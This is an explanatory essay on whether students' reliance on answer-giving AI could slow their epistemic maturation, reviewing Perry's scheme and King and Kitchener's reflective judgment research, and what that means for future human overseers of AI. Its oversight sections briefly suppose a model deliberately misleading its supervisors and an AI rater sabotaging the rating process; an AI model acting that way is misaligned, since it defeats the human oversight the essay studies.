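# Can AI assistance stall the epistemic maturation of future human overseers?

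## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Epistemic maturation is the shift, over years, from treating knowledge as certain and handed down to weighing evidence and arguments for oneself. Psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in university students. It matters for AI safety, though few people in that field use the term, because several plans for keeping advanced AI under control depend on humans who can judge what an AI system produces. Students now do much of their work with AI. If that slows their maturation, those who go on to supervise AI in the 2030s may do it worse than they otherwise would have.

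Suppose a first-year student in 2026 has to write about whether rent control helps tenants. Psychologists would call this an ill-structured problem, meaning that nobody can fully specify it or solve it with certainty, so reasonable people disagree. She asks a chatbot, reads four clear paragraphs that end in a verdict, and accepts the verdict. She handles most such questions this way until she graduates. In 2036 an AI company pays her to judge its newest model's answers. She has to pick the better of two fluent, sourced replies to a question about immigration policy.

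Her choice will depend partly on her epistemic assumptions, which are her assumptions about what knowledge is, how certain it can be and what justifies a belief. If she holds the view that the psychologist William Perry called dualism, that every question has a right answer and authorities know it, she will probably look for the reply that sounds more like an authority. If she has moved on to what Perry called multiplicity, she assumes that all opinions are equally good where authorities do not know the answer, so she may as well pick the reply she likes. In both cases the company records her choice even though she has not compared the arguments.

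### What evaluators do

The company wants her choice because it uses human ratings to train its models. In a common method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. If raters prefer confident prose, the model will produce more of it.

An evaluator is anyone who judges AI outputs for training, testing or approval. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair picture of paid evaluation. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, recruited raters online from a pool screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each rater read sentences written by Google's Gemini model, researched them on the web and labeled each one accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. Raters could also answer "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them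 to avoid it. To use the label "disputed" properly, a rater must distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims on which informed people disagree. The researchers counted every "disputed" as "inaccurate" when they computed scores, so the scores don't measure how well the raters made that distinction.

Overseers include more than paid raters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that ordinary users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, become overseers whenever an agent asks for permission to continue. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add professionals such as the senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's diagnoses. They describe overseers' work as including catching wrong outputs, spotting manipulation, and making judgments about justice and fairness, which no instrument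 can measure.

Supervising AI systems gets harder as they improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable once models reach roughly human-level performance, even when a model deliberately misleads its supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Another is to give the human an AI critic that points out flaws in another AI's work. Under either proposal, the human no longer needs to know the answer beforehand but must weigh arguments and evidence from AIs, some of which may be misleading. These proposals are still mostly plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented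 case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### How students use AI

Answer-giving AI is AI that a person uses to get a finished answer, rather than hints, questions or opposing arguments. The term refers to how the AI is used, so the same chatbot could instead have given the student the best cases for and against rent control, then asked her which she found weaker. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) recommends something close to this to teachers, using the AI as a dialogue partner that questions the student's assumptions.

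Most students use AI for schoolwork, but far fewer report using it to replace their own work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94 percent of 1,054 UK undergraduates use generative AI to help with assessed work, while 12 percent have put AI-written text directly into it. In the United States, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 63 percent get answers from it in some form (roughly 44 percent of all teenagers), and 25 percent use an answer unchanged. Most of the users also get help that stops short of an answer, such as feedback on a draft.

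Self-reports are a weak guide to how many students use AI to get answers. When Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 American college students in September, 11 percent said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, and 49 percent thought their peers did. Presumably some students understate their own use and some exaggerate other people's. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), who wrote up the same survey in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, think that copying an answer with little reflection almost surely harms learning and that making quizzes and study guides with AI probably helps it.

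A harder problem is that none of these numbers separates disputed questions from exercises with one right answer. A student who copies the solution to a chemistry problem has not skipped the kind of thinking at issue. The most popular uses are also hard to classify. In the UK survey, 61 percent of students had asked AI to explain a concept. This is often harmless, but Kelly and Burkell count it among the uses that need care, because working out a difficult idea alone may be the ability a teacher hopes to develop.

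### What a stall is

A person's epistemic assumptions stall when they mature more slowly than they would have without the AI. A stalled student keeps the maturity she had already reached and may well be more mature at graduation than she was at eighteen, so tests at both ages could show progress. The stall shows up only when she is compared with similar students who used AI less or used it differently, so it is hard to detect in any one person.

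Medical writers distinguish two related harms, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with setting out together. Deskilling is losing a skill once held, as when a radiologist can no longer read a scan unaided. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the mental work that would have built it, as when a trainee never learns to read a scan. A stall in epistemic maturation is closer to never-skilling, but it affects something broader than a skill, namely a person's view of what makes one reading of the evidence better than another, which she carries from subject to subject. A stall also concerns the pace of development, so she might catch up later.

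Ignorance of a subject is also different from epistemic immaturity. Bowman and colleagues designed their experiments around this kind of ignorance, with non-expert participants who understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some knowledge or skill that the AI model has. Such a person can be fully mature. For example, someone who knows no pharmacology can recognize that and ask what the evidence for a drug looks like and who disagrees. Someone with a pharmacology degree may still believe that every question in the field has an answer in a textbook.

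Mitchell and colleagues describe two kinds of momentary over-trust: automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, which sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission and the user stops reading. Both can affect a thoughtful person at the end of a long shift. The remedies they list, such as enforced breaks and having the overseer write down her own view before she sees the AI's, suit that person well. They would do less for someone whose own view is that the experts must know. If her epistemic maturation has stalled, a better screen, a shorter shift or a reference book will not fix it.

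### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about the supply of evaluators runs as follows.

1. Epistemic maturity grows slowly, over years of education, and many adults never fully reach it.
2. Growth needs certain experiences, such as having to reach and defend a conclusion when authorities disagree, and answer-giving AI removes them.
3. Heavy users of answer-giving AI therefore mature more slowly than they would have without it.
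4. Good oversight of AI on disputed questions needs epistemically mature evaluators.
5. The resulting shortfall would arrive while human evaluators still matter.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all five are true at about 33 percent. The premises are not fully independent, since anyone who accepts the first two already has most of the reason to accept the third, and any of them can be partly true. Even so, finding every premise plausible is not enough to make the conclusion nearly certain.

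The argument joins two literatures that rarely cite each other, so most of the evidence for each step comes from research on other questions. Premises 1 to 3 draw on research into how students develop, and premises 4 and 5 on research into AI oversight. Gaube and colleagues raise the dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, but they treat this as deskilling and cite neither Perry nor Patricia King and Karen Kitchener, the psychologists who continued his line of work. Mitchell and colleagues come nearest to the whole argument. They hold that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills to become expert in it. Critical thinking is central to their case, along with knowledge of the task and awareness of what the system is doing. They describe critical thinking as a capacity that reliance on automation blunts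 or erodes, but do not connect it to the stages through which a person's view of knowledge develops. On the education side, Kelly and Burkell worry about students who never build the capacity for critical thought, but their concern is with the aims of schooling. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) partly connects the two literatures by treating oversight as dependent on reflective capacities spread through society.

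The relevant evidence for premise 1 comes from interviews about ill-structured problems, especially interviews repeated with the same people years later. King and Kitchener's reflective judgment model, which divides development into seven stages, is based on such interviews. Slowness matters to the argument because if the ability developed quickly, a company could teach it to its evaluators in a training course, and nobody would need to worry about what they did at university.

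Premise 2 contains two claims, one about what causes growth and one about what AI takes away. Comparisons of different kinds of teaching provide evidence on the first, but the second requires observing what students do with AI. Kelly and Burkell argue by analogy. A calculator takes over a routine step, usually after the student has learned arithmetic, and leaves the rest of the problem to her. A navigation system takes over the whole task, and a new driver who always uses one may never learn to find her way. Generative AI can do either, and when it writes the whole essay, it takes over analysis and judgment as well. The analogy is reasonable, but it assumes that the student would otherwise have done the thinking, and a student who would have copied the verdict from an encyclopedia loses little by copying it from a chatbot instead.

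Premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because a student may get the missing experiences elsewhere, in a seminar or in arguments with her roommates. Testing it directly requires measuring the epistemic assumptions of heavy and light AI users over several years. A single survey that found less mature assumptions among heavy users would not show whether AI use caused them, since a student who already believes that authorities hold the answers has good reason to ask an AI for them. Random assignment would settle this, but few universities could maintain it for long enough. Experiments that take AI help away after a few weeks or months are easier to run but give only indirect evidence about the premise.

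The natural way to test premise 4 is to give the same AI outputs to evaluators with different epistemic assumptions and compare their verdicts. Scoring those verdicts requires an answer key. Bowman and colleagues use experts or existing test answers, which works for exam questions. Jain and colleagues suspect that researchers may already have no good way to obtain reference answers in some domains, including moral reasoning. The value of maturity is therefore hardest to measure on the questions where it should matter most. Even if an experiment showed that mature evaluators do somewhat better, it would not show that oversight needs them.

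Premise 5 depends on forecasts and on how AI companies work, much more than on psychology. A nineteen-year-old in 2026 will be twenty-nine in 2036, and AI systems already do some of the rating that people used to do. Jain and colleagues expect humans to keep a role even if AI raters become better overall. They argue that human values change, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a wholly new situation without asking them. An AI rater might also sabotage the process, so somebody has to check the raters. A related objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

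These are good reasons to expect that some people will still be judging AI in ten years, but they don't establish how many. If a few hundred specialists do the work, companies can choose the most capable candidates from a very large population, and slower epistemic growth in the average student might hardly affect the quality of those evaluators. That slower growth matters more if everyone who approves an agent's actions has to judge AI, because the evaluators would then include average students.

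## What did Perry find about how students come to see knowledge?

William Perry ran Harvard's Bureau of Study Counsel, an office that helped undergraduates with their academic work. In the early 1950s he and his staff noticed how differently students reacted when their teachers left a question open. Some found it exciting, while others were bewildered or suspected the teacher of playing games. Perry first put this down to personality and expected interviews to show several types of student. Instead he found that students changed from year to year, most of them in roughly the same order. He published the results in 1970 as *Forms of Intellectual and Ethical Development in the College Years*.

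### How Perry did the study

In the 1954–55 academic year, Perry's staff gave 313 first-year students a questionnaire about their educational views, then invited some with a wide range of outlooks to be interviewed. Thirty-one took part, 27 men and 4 women. At the end of the decade, Perry added a second group of 109 randomly chosen first-year students, 85 of them men. Staff interviewed the students toward the end of each academic year until graduation. Some missed a year or dropped out, but the 464 recorded interviews include complete four-year records for 84 students.

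The interviewer first asked what had stood out for the student that year, and then asked for examples. The interviewer did not ask what knowledge was or how certain it could be, so students could not guess which view of knowledge the interviewer hoped to hear. However, one student might talk about a history paper and another about losing his faith, which made the interviews hard to compare. Patricia King and Karen Kitchener later avoided this problem by asking everyone about the same disputed questions.

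Perry worked out his scheme from the first group and tested it on the second. He gave judges transcripts and a written guide to the scheme, and asked them to place the students independently. The judges agreed much more often than they would have by chance, so the descriptions were clear enough for other people to use. But their agreement doesn't show that students elsewhere develop in the same way. Perry based the descriptions on Harvard students, so it is not very surprising that they also fit the next few classes at Harvard.

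### The nine positions

The scheme has nine steps, which Perry called positions rather than stages, partly because he made no assumption about how long a person would stay in one. Härkki, Thorström and colleagues (2025) sort the nine into four groups in *Generative AI highlights the contrast between students’ dualistic epistemic practices*, and the table below uses the same groups. Its example is the student who has to write about whether rent control helps tenants, imagined at each position.

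| Group | Position | How she sees the question |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | 1 | Rent control helps tenants or it doesn't. Her lecturer knows which, and she should learn the answer. |
| Dualism | 2 | Two lecturers disagree. One of them must be confused, or is hiding the answer so that students will practice finding it. |
| Multiplicity | 3 | Economists have not found the answer yet, but they will. Until then she can't see how anyone can grade her essay fairly. |
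| Multiplicity | 4 | Everyone has a right to an opinion on questions like this, and nobody can call hers wrong. Or she weighs the evidence, because this lecturer gives good grades for it. |
| Contextual relativism | 5 | It depends on which tenants, over how many years, and what counts as help. Once she has specified these, the evidence supports some answers better than others. |
| Contextual relativism | 6 | The evidence will never settle the matter completely, and she realizes that she will have to take a stand anyway. |
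| Commitment | 7 | She takes one. She campaigns for a rent cap in her city, knowing that she may be wrong. |
| Commitment | 8 | She finds out what her stand involves, such as how hard to push it and how to treat friends who disagree. |
| Commitment | 9 | She expects to keep reconsidering this commitment, and others, for the rest of her life. |

Through Perry's first four positions, a student keeps believing that real knowledge consists of right answers. At position 2 she explains disagreement away, and at position 3 she treats it as temporary. By position 4 she sees too much disagreement to call it temporary, so she treats part of life as a separate area where there are no right answers and, she thinks, no wrong ones either.

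Perry found two versions of position 4, and the table gives both. Some students turned "everyone has a right to an opinion" against their teachers. Others noticed that certain teachers wanted them to compare interpretations and back them with evidence, and learned to do it because those teachers wanted it. A student in the second group can write an essay that looks like position 5 work while still assuming that the teacher decides what counts as good. Essays were therefore poor evidence of a person's epistemic assumptions even before chatbots could write balanced ones on request.

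### Why the move to position 5 is the largest

Perry described the change at position 5 as a drastic revolution. Until then, the student assumes that questions normally have right answers and treats those that depend on context as exceptions. At position 5, she comes to see all claims as dependent on context, including the ones her teachers make, and right-or-wrong answers become the special case. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but only in flat space.

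She also comes to see a professor as someone with more practice at a kind of reasoning she can do herself, rather than as someone who has the answers. She can therefore find a professor's argument weak and say why. At position 2 she could only conclude that the professor was a bad authority, and at position 4 that they had different opinions. If premise 4 is right, an evaluator who reads two fluent AI answers to a disputed question needs this ability to find weaknesses in an argument and explain them.

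The word "relativism" can be confusing here because many people use it for the view that anything goes. In Perry's scheme that view is closer to multiplicity, which the student leaves behind at position 5. A relativist in Perry's sense who says that the effect of rent control is relative must be able to say what it is relative to, and that more specific claim can be wrong. *Discussion--Perry* (2015), a study guide to the book from Improve with Metacognition, gives "contextualism" as a clearer word.

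Students seldom described the revolution as happening at a particular moment. They tended to notice afterward that they had been thinking in the new way for some time, first in one course and then in several. If people rarely notice this change as it happens, they are unlikely to notice when it fails to happen. Surveys that ask students whether AI has held back their thinking will therefore provide little evidence of whether it has.

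Härkki and colleagues, citing studies published between 1970 and 2015, report that a clear majority of university students are below position 5. They consider reaching it a significant challenge for teacher training, which expects its graduates to have done so, and they found that most of the Finnish student teachers they studied approached ChatGPT as dualists. The earlier studies support the claim in premise 1 that many people never fully mature. Because those studies all predate ChatGPT, they also mean that a dualist who uses AI heavily in 2026 might well have been a dualist without it.

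### Temporizing, retreat and escape

Not all of Perry's students advanced steadily, and he named three ways in which students failed to advance. His description of these is the original account of a stall, though he compared students with their own earlier interviews, not with how they would have developed under other conditions.

A student who temporizes stays at one position for a year or more. She may be exploring that position, or she may see the next step and hesitate to take it. Some of Perry's temporizers later moved on, so a pause need not do lasting harm and may even help a student get used to a new way of thinking. Lee Knefelkamp, who did much to bring Perry's work into teaching, conceded in her introduction to a later edition that the concept might need modification. *My Overall Summary of Readings*, a set of notes on that introduction, also records her point that people can temporarily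 fall back on earlier positions in an unfamiliar setting. Testing newly hired evaluators in their first week might therefore make them look less mature than they are.

Retreat means going back to dualism after finding out how much people disagree. The student settles into the certainty of position 2 or 3, often with some anger at people who see things differently. Knefelkamp distinguished the innocent dualism of a beginner from "the pernicious dualism of the angry bigot". More exposure to opposing views could help a beginner, who has not yet had to deal with serious disagreement, but could do nothing for someone in retreat, who has already rejected it.

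Escape happens around positions 4 and 5. The student understands that intelligent people can defend many views, and she uses this as a reason never to settle on one. Some of these students drifted, while others threw themselves into getting good grades or mastering a technique, and so avoided asking what they themselves thought.

Answer-giving AI could plausibly make each of these easier. A temporizer could use it to get through another year's essays without taking the next step, and someone in retreat could defer to its confident answers. A student who wants to escape could have it write the balanced essay for her. These are guesses that Perry's interviews can't test, but the interviews do show that students stalled in the 1950s, before AI assistants existed.

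### How well the scheme has held up

Perry drew his general pattern from a narrow sample. Harvard students in the 1950s were mostly wealthy or academically exceptional, and he used almost only the men's interviews to illustrate and test the scheme. He also followed nobody outside college, so his data can't separate the effect of a college education from the effect of growing from eighteen to twenty-two. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the scheme to argue about what AI does to education.

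Perry admitted that the scheme has the values of a liberal-arts education built into it, in a passage that Improve with Metacognition's guide reproduces. The later positions describe the kind of person Harvard's teachers hoped to produce, so calling them "higher" is partly a value judgment. The objection has less force for AI oversight than for psychology in general, because an evaluator's job involves comparing arguments. Believing that arguments can be better or worse helps her choose between two arguments about immigration policy, whether or not a liberal-arts college would value that belief.

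Perry's scheme seems to change subject after position 5. Through position 5, it describes what students take knowledge to be. From position 6 on, it describes how they choose careers, beliefs and responsibilities in a world without certainty, which most psychologists would call identity. A person might move from position 7 to position 9 without changing how she judges evidence. Knefelkamp replied that positions 2 through 5 are the ones that matter for student learning. Those positions are also enough for the argument about AI, which requires only that evaluators reason as people do at position 5.

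Another criticism is that nobody holds a single position across all subjects. According to a University at Buffalo summary of the scheme, a person can be at different stages in different subjects, and Härkki and colleagues also accept that beliefs about knowledge vary by discipline. A law student may weigh precedents carefully and still assume that medicine consists of facts that doctors know. A company that tested its evaluators on one subject could therefore be wrong about how they would judge another.

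The best-known challenge came from four psychologists, Mary Belenky, Blythe Clinchy, Nancy Goldberger and Jill Tarule, who interviewed 135 women for *Women's Ways of Knowing* (1986). Most of the women were students or recent graduates, and the rest were clients of agencies that helped mothers. The psychologists described five outlooks. Some women felt unable to know anything. The psychologists called this outlook silence, and it has no counterpart among Perry's undergraduates. A second group took their knowledge from authorities, much like Perry's dualists. A third trusted their own intuition over any expert, which resembles multiplicity but is more private and less combative. A fourth had learned methods for judging claims, and a fifth had gone on to combine what they learned from others with their own experience.

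The authors also distinguished separate knowing, in which a person looks for what is wrong with an idea, from connected knowing, in which she first tries to see why somebody would believe it. Harvard seminars rewarded the separate kind, so a rater trained on Perry's transcripts might have underrated a woman who reasoned in the connected way. AI companies could make the same mistake if they screen evaluators by how combatively they argue. But the four authors interviewed no men, so they could not show that men and women differ.

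In 1986 Marcia Baxter Magolda, an education researcher at Miami University in Ohio, began yearly interviews with 101 first-year students, about half of them women. She sorted their answers into four ways of knowing. Absolute knowers assume that knowledge is certain and that authorities have it. Transitional knowers think that some of it is uncertain. Independent knowers treat most of it as uncertain and everyone as entitled to a view. Contextual knowers judge claims by the evidence in their context. The order is close to Perry's, and men and women went through it in the same way. Within the first three ways of knowing she found two styles, one more common among women and the other among men, but they overlapped a good deal.

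Her findings on when students reached each way of knowing matter more to the argument about AI than her comparison of men and women. Absolute knowing was common in the first two years of college, and transitional knowing was the most common in the later years. Independent knowing became the most common only in the interviews a year after graduation. Contextual knowing, the nearest equivalent to Perry's position 5, appeared in about 2 percent of interviews in the final year of college and about 12 percent a year later. Seventy participants stayed in the study after college, which let her track their assumptions as they worked or studied further.

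If Baxter Magolda is right, much of the growth that AI oversight would need comes after university. A student whom AI slows down at twenty could still catch up at work. But she could also join an office where everyone asks a chatbot first, and then the argument has to cover employers as well as universities. Baxter Magolda's participants were nearly all white and came from one American university, so the percentages may not apply to other populations even if the order does.

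Evidence from other countries is thinner than the number of participants suggests. *The Perry Scheme* (Zhang, 2004) brings together five studies of 2,269 students at 12 universities in three cultures, but all five used the same questionnaire, which Zhang designed to measure Perry's positions. In *Cognitive development and student approaches to learning* (2001), Zhang and Watkins gave it to 67 American and 193 mainland Chinese students. The students' scores were related in predictable ways to how they studied, which suggests that the questionnaire measures something real in both countries. But the pattern of development differed between the two groups, which counts against a single sequence that students follow everywhere.

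Questionnaires of this kind are much cheaper than Perry's interviews, but they record which statements students agree with, and a student can agree that knowledge depends on context without ever reasoning that way. AI companies recruit raters in many countries, and in most of those countries nobody has interviewed the same people year after year, as Perry did, about how their thinking had changed.

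## How slowly does reflective judgment grow?

As doctoral students at the University of Minnesota in the 1970s, Patricia King and Karen Kitchener asked whether people's views of knowledge keep changing after the point where Perry's scheme turns to careers and commitments. They built a seven-stage model of how people reach "reflective judgment", their name for the most developed way of handling disputed questions. Brabeck (1994) reports in *A Review of Developing Reflective Judgment* that 32 studies with more than 1,700 participants had tested the model by the mid-1990s. These studies are the main evidence for premise 1, that epistemic maturity grows slowly and many adults never fully reach it.

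### The seven stages

In *Reflective Judgment*, King and Kitchener (2004) give each stage its own view of knowledge and its own way of justifying beliefs. The two are related, because someone who thinks facts can simply be seen has no reason to weigh evidence. The table below summarizes the descriptions in the University of Michigan's *The Reflective Judgment Stages*.

| Level | Stage | What she takes knowledge to be | How she justifies a belief |
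|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-reflective | 1 | Whatever she has seen. She doesn't notice that people disagree. | She sees no need to. |
| Pre-reflective | 2 | Certain. If she doesn't have it, somebody else does. | An authority, such as a parent or teacher, believes it too. |
| Pre-reflective | 3 | Certain in some areas and temporarily uncertain in others. | She cites authorities where they have an answer. Elsewhere she gives her opinion. |
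| Quasi-reflective | 4 | Always partly uncertain, because data go missing and people misreport them. | She gives reasons and evidence, but may choose the evidence that fits what she already believes. |
| Quasi-reflective | 5 | Interpretation, because everyone sees the evidence from some perspective. | She follows the rules of a particular field or context, and struggles to choose between contexts. |
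| Reflective | 6 | Conclusions that people construct from many sources. | She compares evidence and expert opinion from different perspectives. |
| Reflective | 7 | The most reasonable result of inquiry so far, which new evidence may overturn. | She considers the weight of the evidence, how much a conclusion explains and what would happen if it were wrong. |

Someone reasoning at stage 2 told an interviewer, "If it is on the news, it has to be true." Someone at stage 4 compared evolution to the building of the pyramids: "I don't think we'll ever know. Who are you going to ask?" A participant at stage 7 thought it very probable that the Egyptians had built the pyramids. This participant was uncomfortable calling such views right or wrong, and preferred to call them "more or less in keeping with what the facts seem to be".

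Neither of the last two speakers claims to be certain. The stage 4 speaker takes the question no further because there is no proof, and another participant at that stage said two opposing views were equally accurate because nobody could prove either. The stage 7 speaker considers some answers much more probable than others, even without proof.

Stages 1 to 4 largely match Perry's dualism and multiplicity, and stages 5 and 6 roughly match his contextual relativism. King and Kitchener separate stages 5 and 6 because people can learn to judge arguments within one field before they can compare arguments from different fields. Suppose the student writing about rent control finds an economist's study of rents and a sociologist's interviews with tenants. At stage 5 she can judge whether each is good work of its kind, and at stage 6 she can also say what the two together imply about whether tenants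 benefit.

### How the interview works

The Reflective Judgment Interview takes about an hour. A trained interviewer presents four problems, each consisting of two contradictory views. The original problems concern the building of the pyramids, the accuracy of news reporting, the origin of human beings and the safety of chemical additives in food. The interviewer asks for the participant's own view and then asks standard follow-up questions, called probes. These include what supports the view, how certain it is, whether one of the opposing views is right or at least better, and how experts can disagree about the question. If a participant won't take a side, the interviewer asks why, and whether they ever could.

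Raters then read the transcripts and give each problem up to three stage scores, starting with the stage they see most. *Personal epistemologies and social representations*, by Pirttilä-Backman, Ahola and Sakki, gives examples from Finnish research that used the interview. The rater writes 654 if most of a participant's arguments fit stage 6, some clearly fit stage 5 and a few fit stage 4, or 333 if they all fit stage 3. The researchers combine these scores into one number for each problem, then average across the problems. An overall score of 3.6 therefore means that a person used a mixture of stages, mainly 3 and 4.

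Van Aalst and Katz (1999), in *Developing Reflective Judgment*, a review of King and Kitchener's 1994 book of the same name, report that when people took the interview twice, their two scores correlated at 0.87 after two weeks and 0.71 after three months. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.) They also report that two raters count as agreeing if their scores differ by less than one stage. This is a generous standard, because the average student changes by less than half a stage during college. Averaging over four problems and many people removes much of the error, so the group means are more reliable than any one person's score.

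The score depends on how people defend a view, not on which view they hold. Pirttilä-Backman and colleagues report that among 142 Finnish adults, everyone with the highest scores accepted evolution, but so did many people with low scores. Those who accepted both evolution and creation averaged 4.7, those who accepted only evolution averaged 4.3, and those who accepted only creation averaged 3.8. Only the difference between 4.7 and 3.8 was statistically significant. An evaluator could likewise pick the better of two AI answers for a stage 2 reason, such as that it cites a famous university, and her record of correct choices would not reveal this.

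Interviews are expensive, so Kitchener and her colleagues later developed the Reasoning about Current Issues test, which takes 30 to 45 minutes and needs no raters. A student reads about a dispute, for example over immigration policy, and writes a short statement of her view. She then rates and ranks a list of statements by how closely they resemble hers. Most of them each express the assumptions of one stage, but a few are grammatical and meaningless. The researchers added these to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive. If a student picks one, they discard her answers about that dispute.

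People score about one stage higher on this test than in the interview, presumably because recognizing a good argument is easier than producing one. The interview gives the lower estimate because it measures the functional level, the reasoning a person shows without help. Anyone who compared today's AI users' scores on the test with older interview scores would therefore see an apparent improvement even if reasoning had not improved.

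### Ten years of interviews

In 1977 King and Kitchener interviewed 80 people: high school juniors, college juniors and third-year doctoral students. They matched the two younger groups to the doctoral students in gender and academic aptitude, since the doctoral students might otherwise have scored higher simply because doctoral programs admit able people. The researchers repeated the interviews in 1979, 1983 and 1987, and 53 people took part in the last round.

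| Cohort in 1977 | Mean score, 1977 | Mean score, 1987 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school juniors | 2.77 | 5.29 | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| College juniors | 3.76 | 5.05 | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| Doctoral students | 5.67 | 6.21 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

At these rates, the youngest cohort took about four years to rise one stage and the college cohort almost eight. The doctoral students would have needed nearly twenty years, although they started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. No company could put its evaluators through a training course that long.

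The pace was uneven, however. Van Aalst and Katz report that the youngest cohort's mean rose most between 1979 and 1983, from 3.9 to 5.3, or 0.35 of a stage per year. (Their means for this cohort differ slightly from those in the table.) Three-quarters of the participants were in college during those years. Baxter Magolda found very little contextual knowing before graduation, so these students seem to have matured earlier than hers. The cohort already in college in 1977 fits her account better, since all its growth in the table came after junior year.

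Participant 105, one of the high school students, scored 3.17 in 1977, with mostly stage 3 reasoning and some stage 4. The score rose to 3.96 in 1979, when stage 4 was dominant, then to 5.67 in 1983, mostly stage 6, and 6.59 in 1987, mostly stage 7. This participant ended far above the cohort's average, but still took ten years to get from treating uncertainty as temporary to reasoning like the interviewee who thought it very probable that the Egyptians built the pyramids.

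Participant 417, a college junior in 1977, developed more slowly over the decade. The scores were 3.92, 3.63, 4.54 and 4.96, so the second interview looks like a small step backward. It may have been one of the pauses that Perry described, or the raters may have been a little stricter that year. If the study had ended in 1979, nobody could have distinguished this participant from someone whose development had stopped permanently.

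Six other studies, following 180 people for between three months and four years, found the same general pattern. King and Kitchener report that between 0 and 16 percent of scores fell from one interview to the next, depending on the study, while the rest rose or stayed the same. Studies that lasted three or four months found the smallest changes, and those that lasted at least a year usually found significant growth, except among adult first-year students and advanced doctoral students. The Reasoning about Current Issues test gave similar results, with first-year students' scores rising by about a third of a standard deviation over the year. Those who started lowest gained most, but some of that is probably a statistical effect, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time.

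An experiment that gives students a chatbot for one semester could therefore hardly show a stall on these measures, because even students without a chatbot grow too little in that time for a slowdown to be detectable.

### Where most people stopped

Following people for years is the best way to see growth, but it doesn't show how mature the general population is. For that, King and Kitchener drew on 25 studies in which more than 1,500 Americans took the interview once.

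| Group | Mean interview score |
|---|---|
| High school students | 3.2 |
| First-year college students | 3.6 |
| College seniors | 4.0 |
| Early graduate students | 4.6 |
| Advanced doctoral students | 5.3 |
| Adults not in education, without a degree | 3.6 |
| Adults not in education, with a degree | 4.3 |

Only the advanced doctoral students consistently used the assumptions of reflective thinking. The average college senior had learned that uncertainty is a normal part of knowledge, but was still at the stage where people tend to pick evidence that suits them. The average adult without a degree scored the same as a first-year student.

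The studies that report distributions, and not just averages, found only a small mature minority. Mines, King and colleagues (1990), in *Stages of Intellectual Development and Associated Critical Thinking Skills in College Students*, interviewed 100 students at a large midwestern university. Ten scored at stage 6 or 7, even though 40 were graduate students. The proportion was similar in Finland, where 12 percent of the 142 adults averaged 5.5 or more and 64 percent averaged below 4.5. Those adults ranged from people with little specialized education to established engineers and doctors.

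Most people, then, did not reach reflective thinking even decades before chatbots could answer questions. An AI company that recruited evaluators at random from these samples would have hired mostly people at stages 3 and 4.

These figures also mean that a stall could do only limited harm to the average student. College seniors scored only 0.4 of a stage higher than first-year students, so if answer-giving AI stopped all growth during college, the average student would graduate at about 3.6 instead of 4.0. That would be a real loss, but from an already low level. The able students in the ten-year study had more to lose, since their mean rose by about 1.4 stages in four years. Companies that want capable evaluators would presumably recruit from students like them.

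A change this small is hard to detect. Suppose heavy AI use halved the growth of 0.4, and scores varied as much as they did among the seniors Mines and colleagues interviewed (a standard deviation of 0.56). To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the end of college, researchers would need to interview about 120 heavy users and 120 light users. After only one year, they would need about 1,100 of each. Interviewing everyone at the start as well would reduce these numbers, but each person would then need two interviews.

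### Did education cause the growth?

Like Perry's study, the ten-year study can't easily separate the effects of education from those of getting older. The problem grew over time because all but one of the high school cohort eventually earned a bachelor's degree, leaving almost nobody to show how able people develop without going to college. Van Aalst and Katz consider this a major gap in the research and suggest that closing it would require studies of younger children.

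If reflective judgment grows mainly because the brain matures, a chatbot can do little to delay it. If it grows because students have to defend conclusions to people who disagree, a chatbot could slow it by giving them fewer occasions to do so.

The cross-sectional averages suggest, at least weakly, that education contributes to growth. Adults without degrees were older than first-year students but scored no higher, which would be odd if age alone produced growth. Adults with degrees scored 0.7 of a stage higher than those without. Some of that gap may have existed before college, however, since young people who already enjoy weighing arguments are probably more likely to enroll and finish. The same caution applies to doctoral students, whom admissions committees may select partly for this kind of reasoning.

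Academic ability explains only some of the differences in reflective judgment between educational levels. King and Kitchener cite an analysis of 8,537 students at seven colleges and universities who took the Reasoning about Current Issues test. Graduate students scored higher than medical students, who scored higher than undergraduates. Differences by educational level remained after the researchers adjusted for aptitude and earlier grades. Seniors also scored higher than students in their first two years. The adjustment could not account for traits the researchers did not measure, such as how much students liked argument before they arrived.

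A third of the participants had dropped out of the ten-year study by 1987, and if the people who enjoyed such questions were the ones who stayed, the final means are too high. King and Kitchener separately analyzed the 38 people who took part in all four rounds and found the same upward pattern. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the growth, but the 38 may have grown more than the people who left would have. Repeated interviews could also have raised the scores, because participants had years to think about the same four problems.

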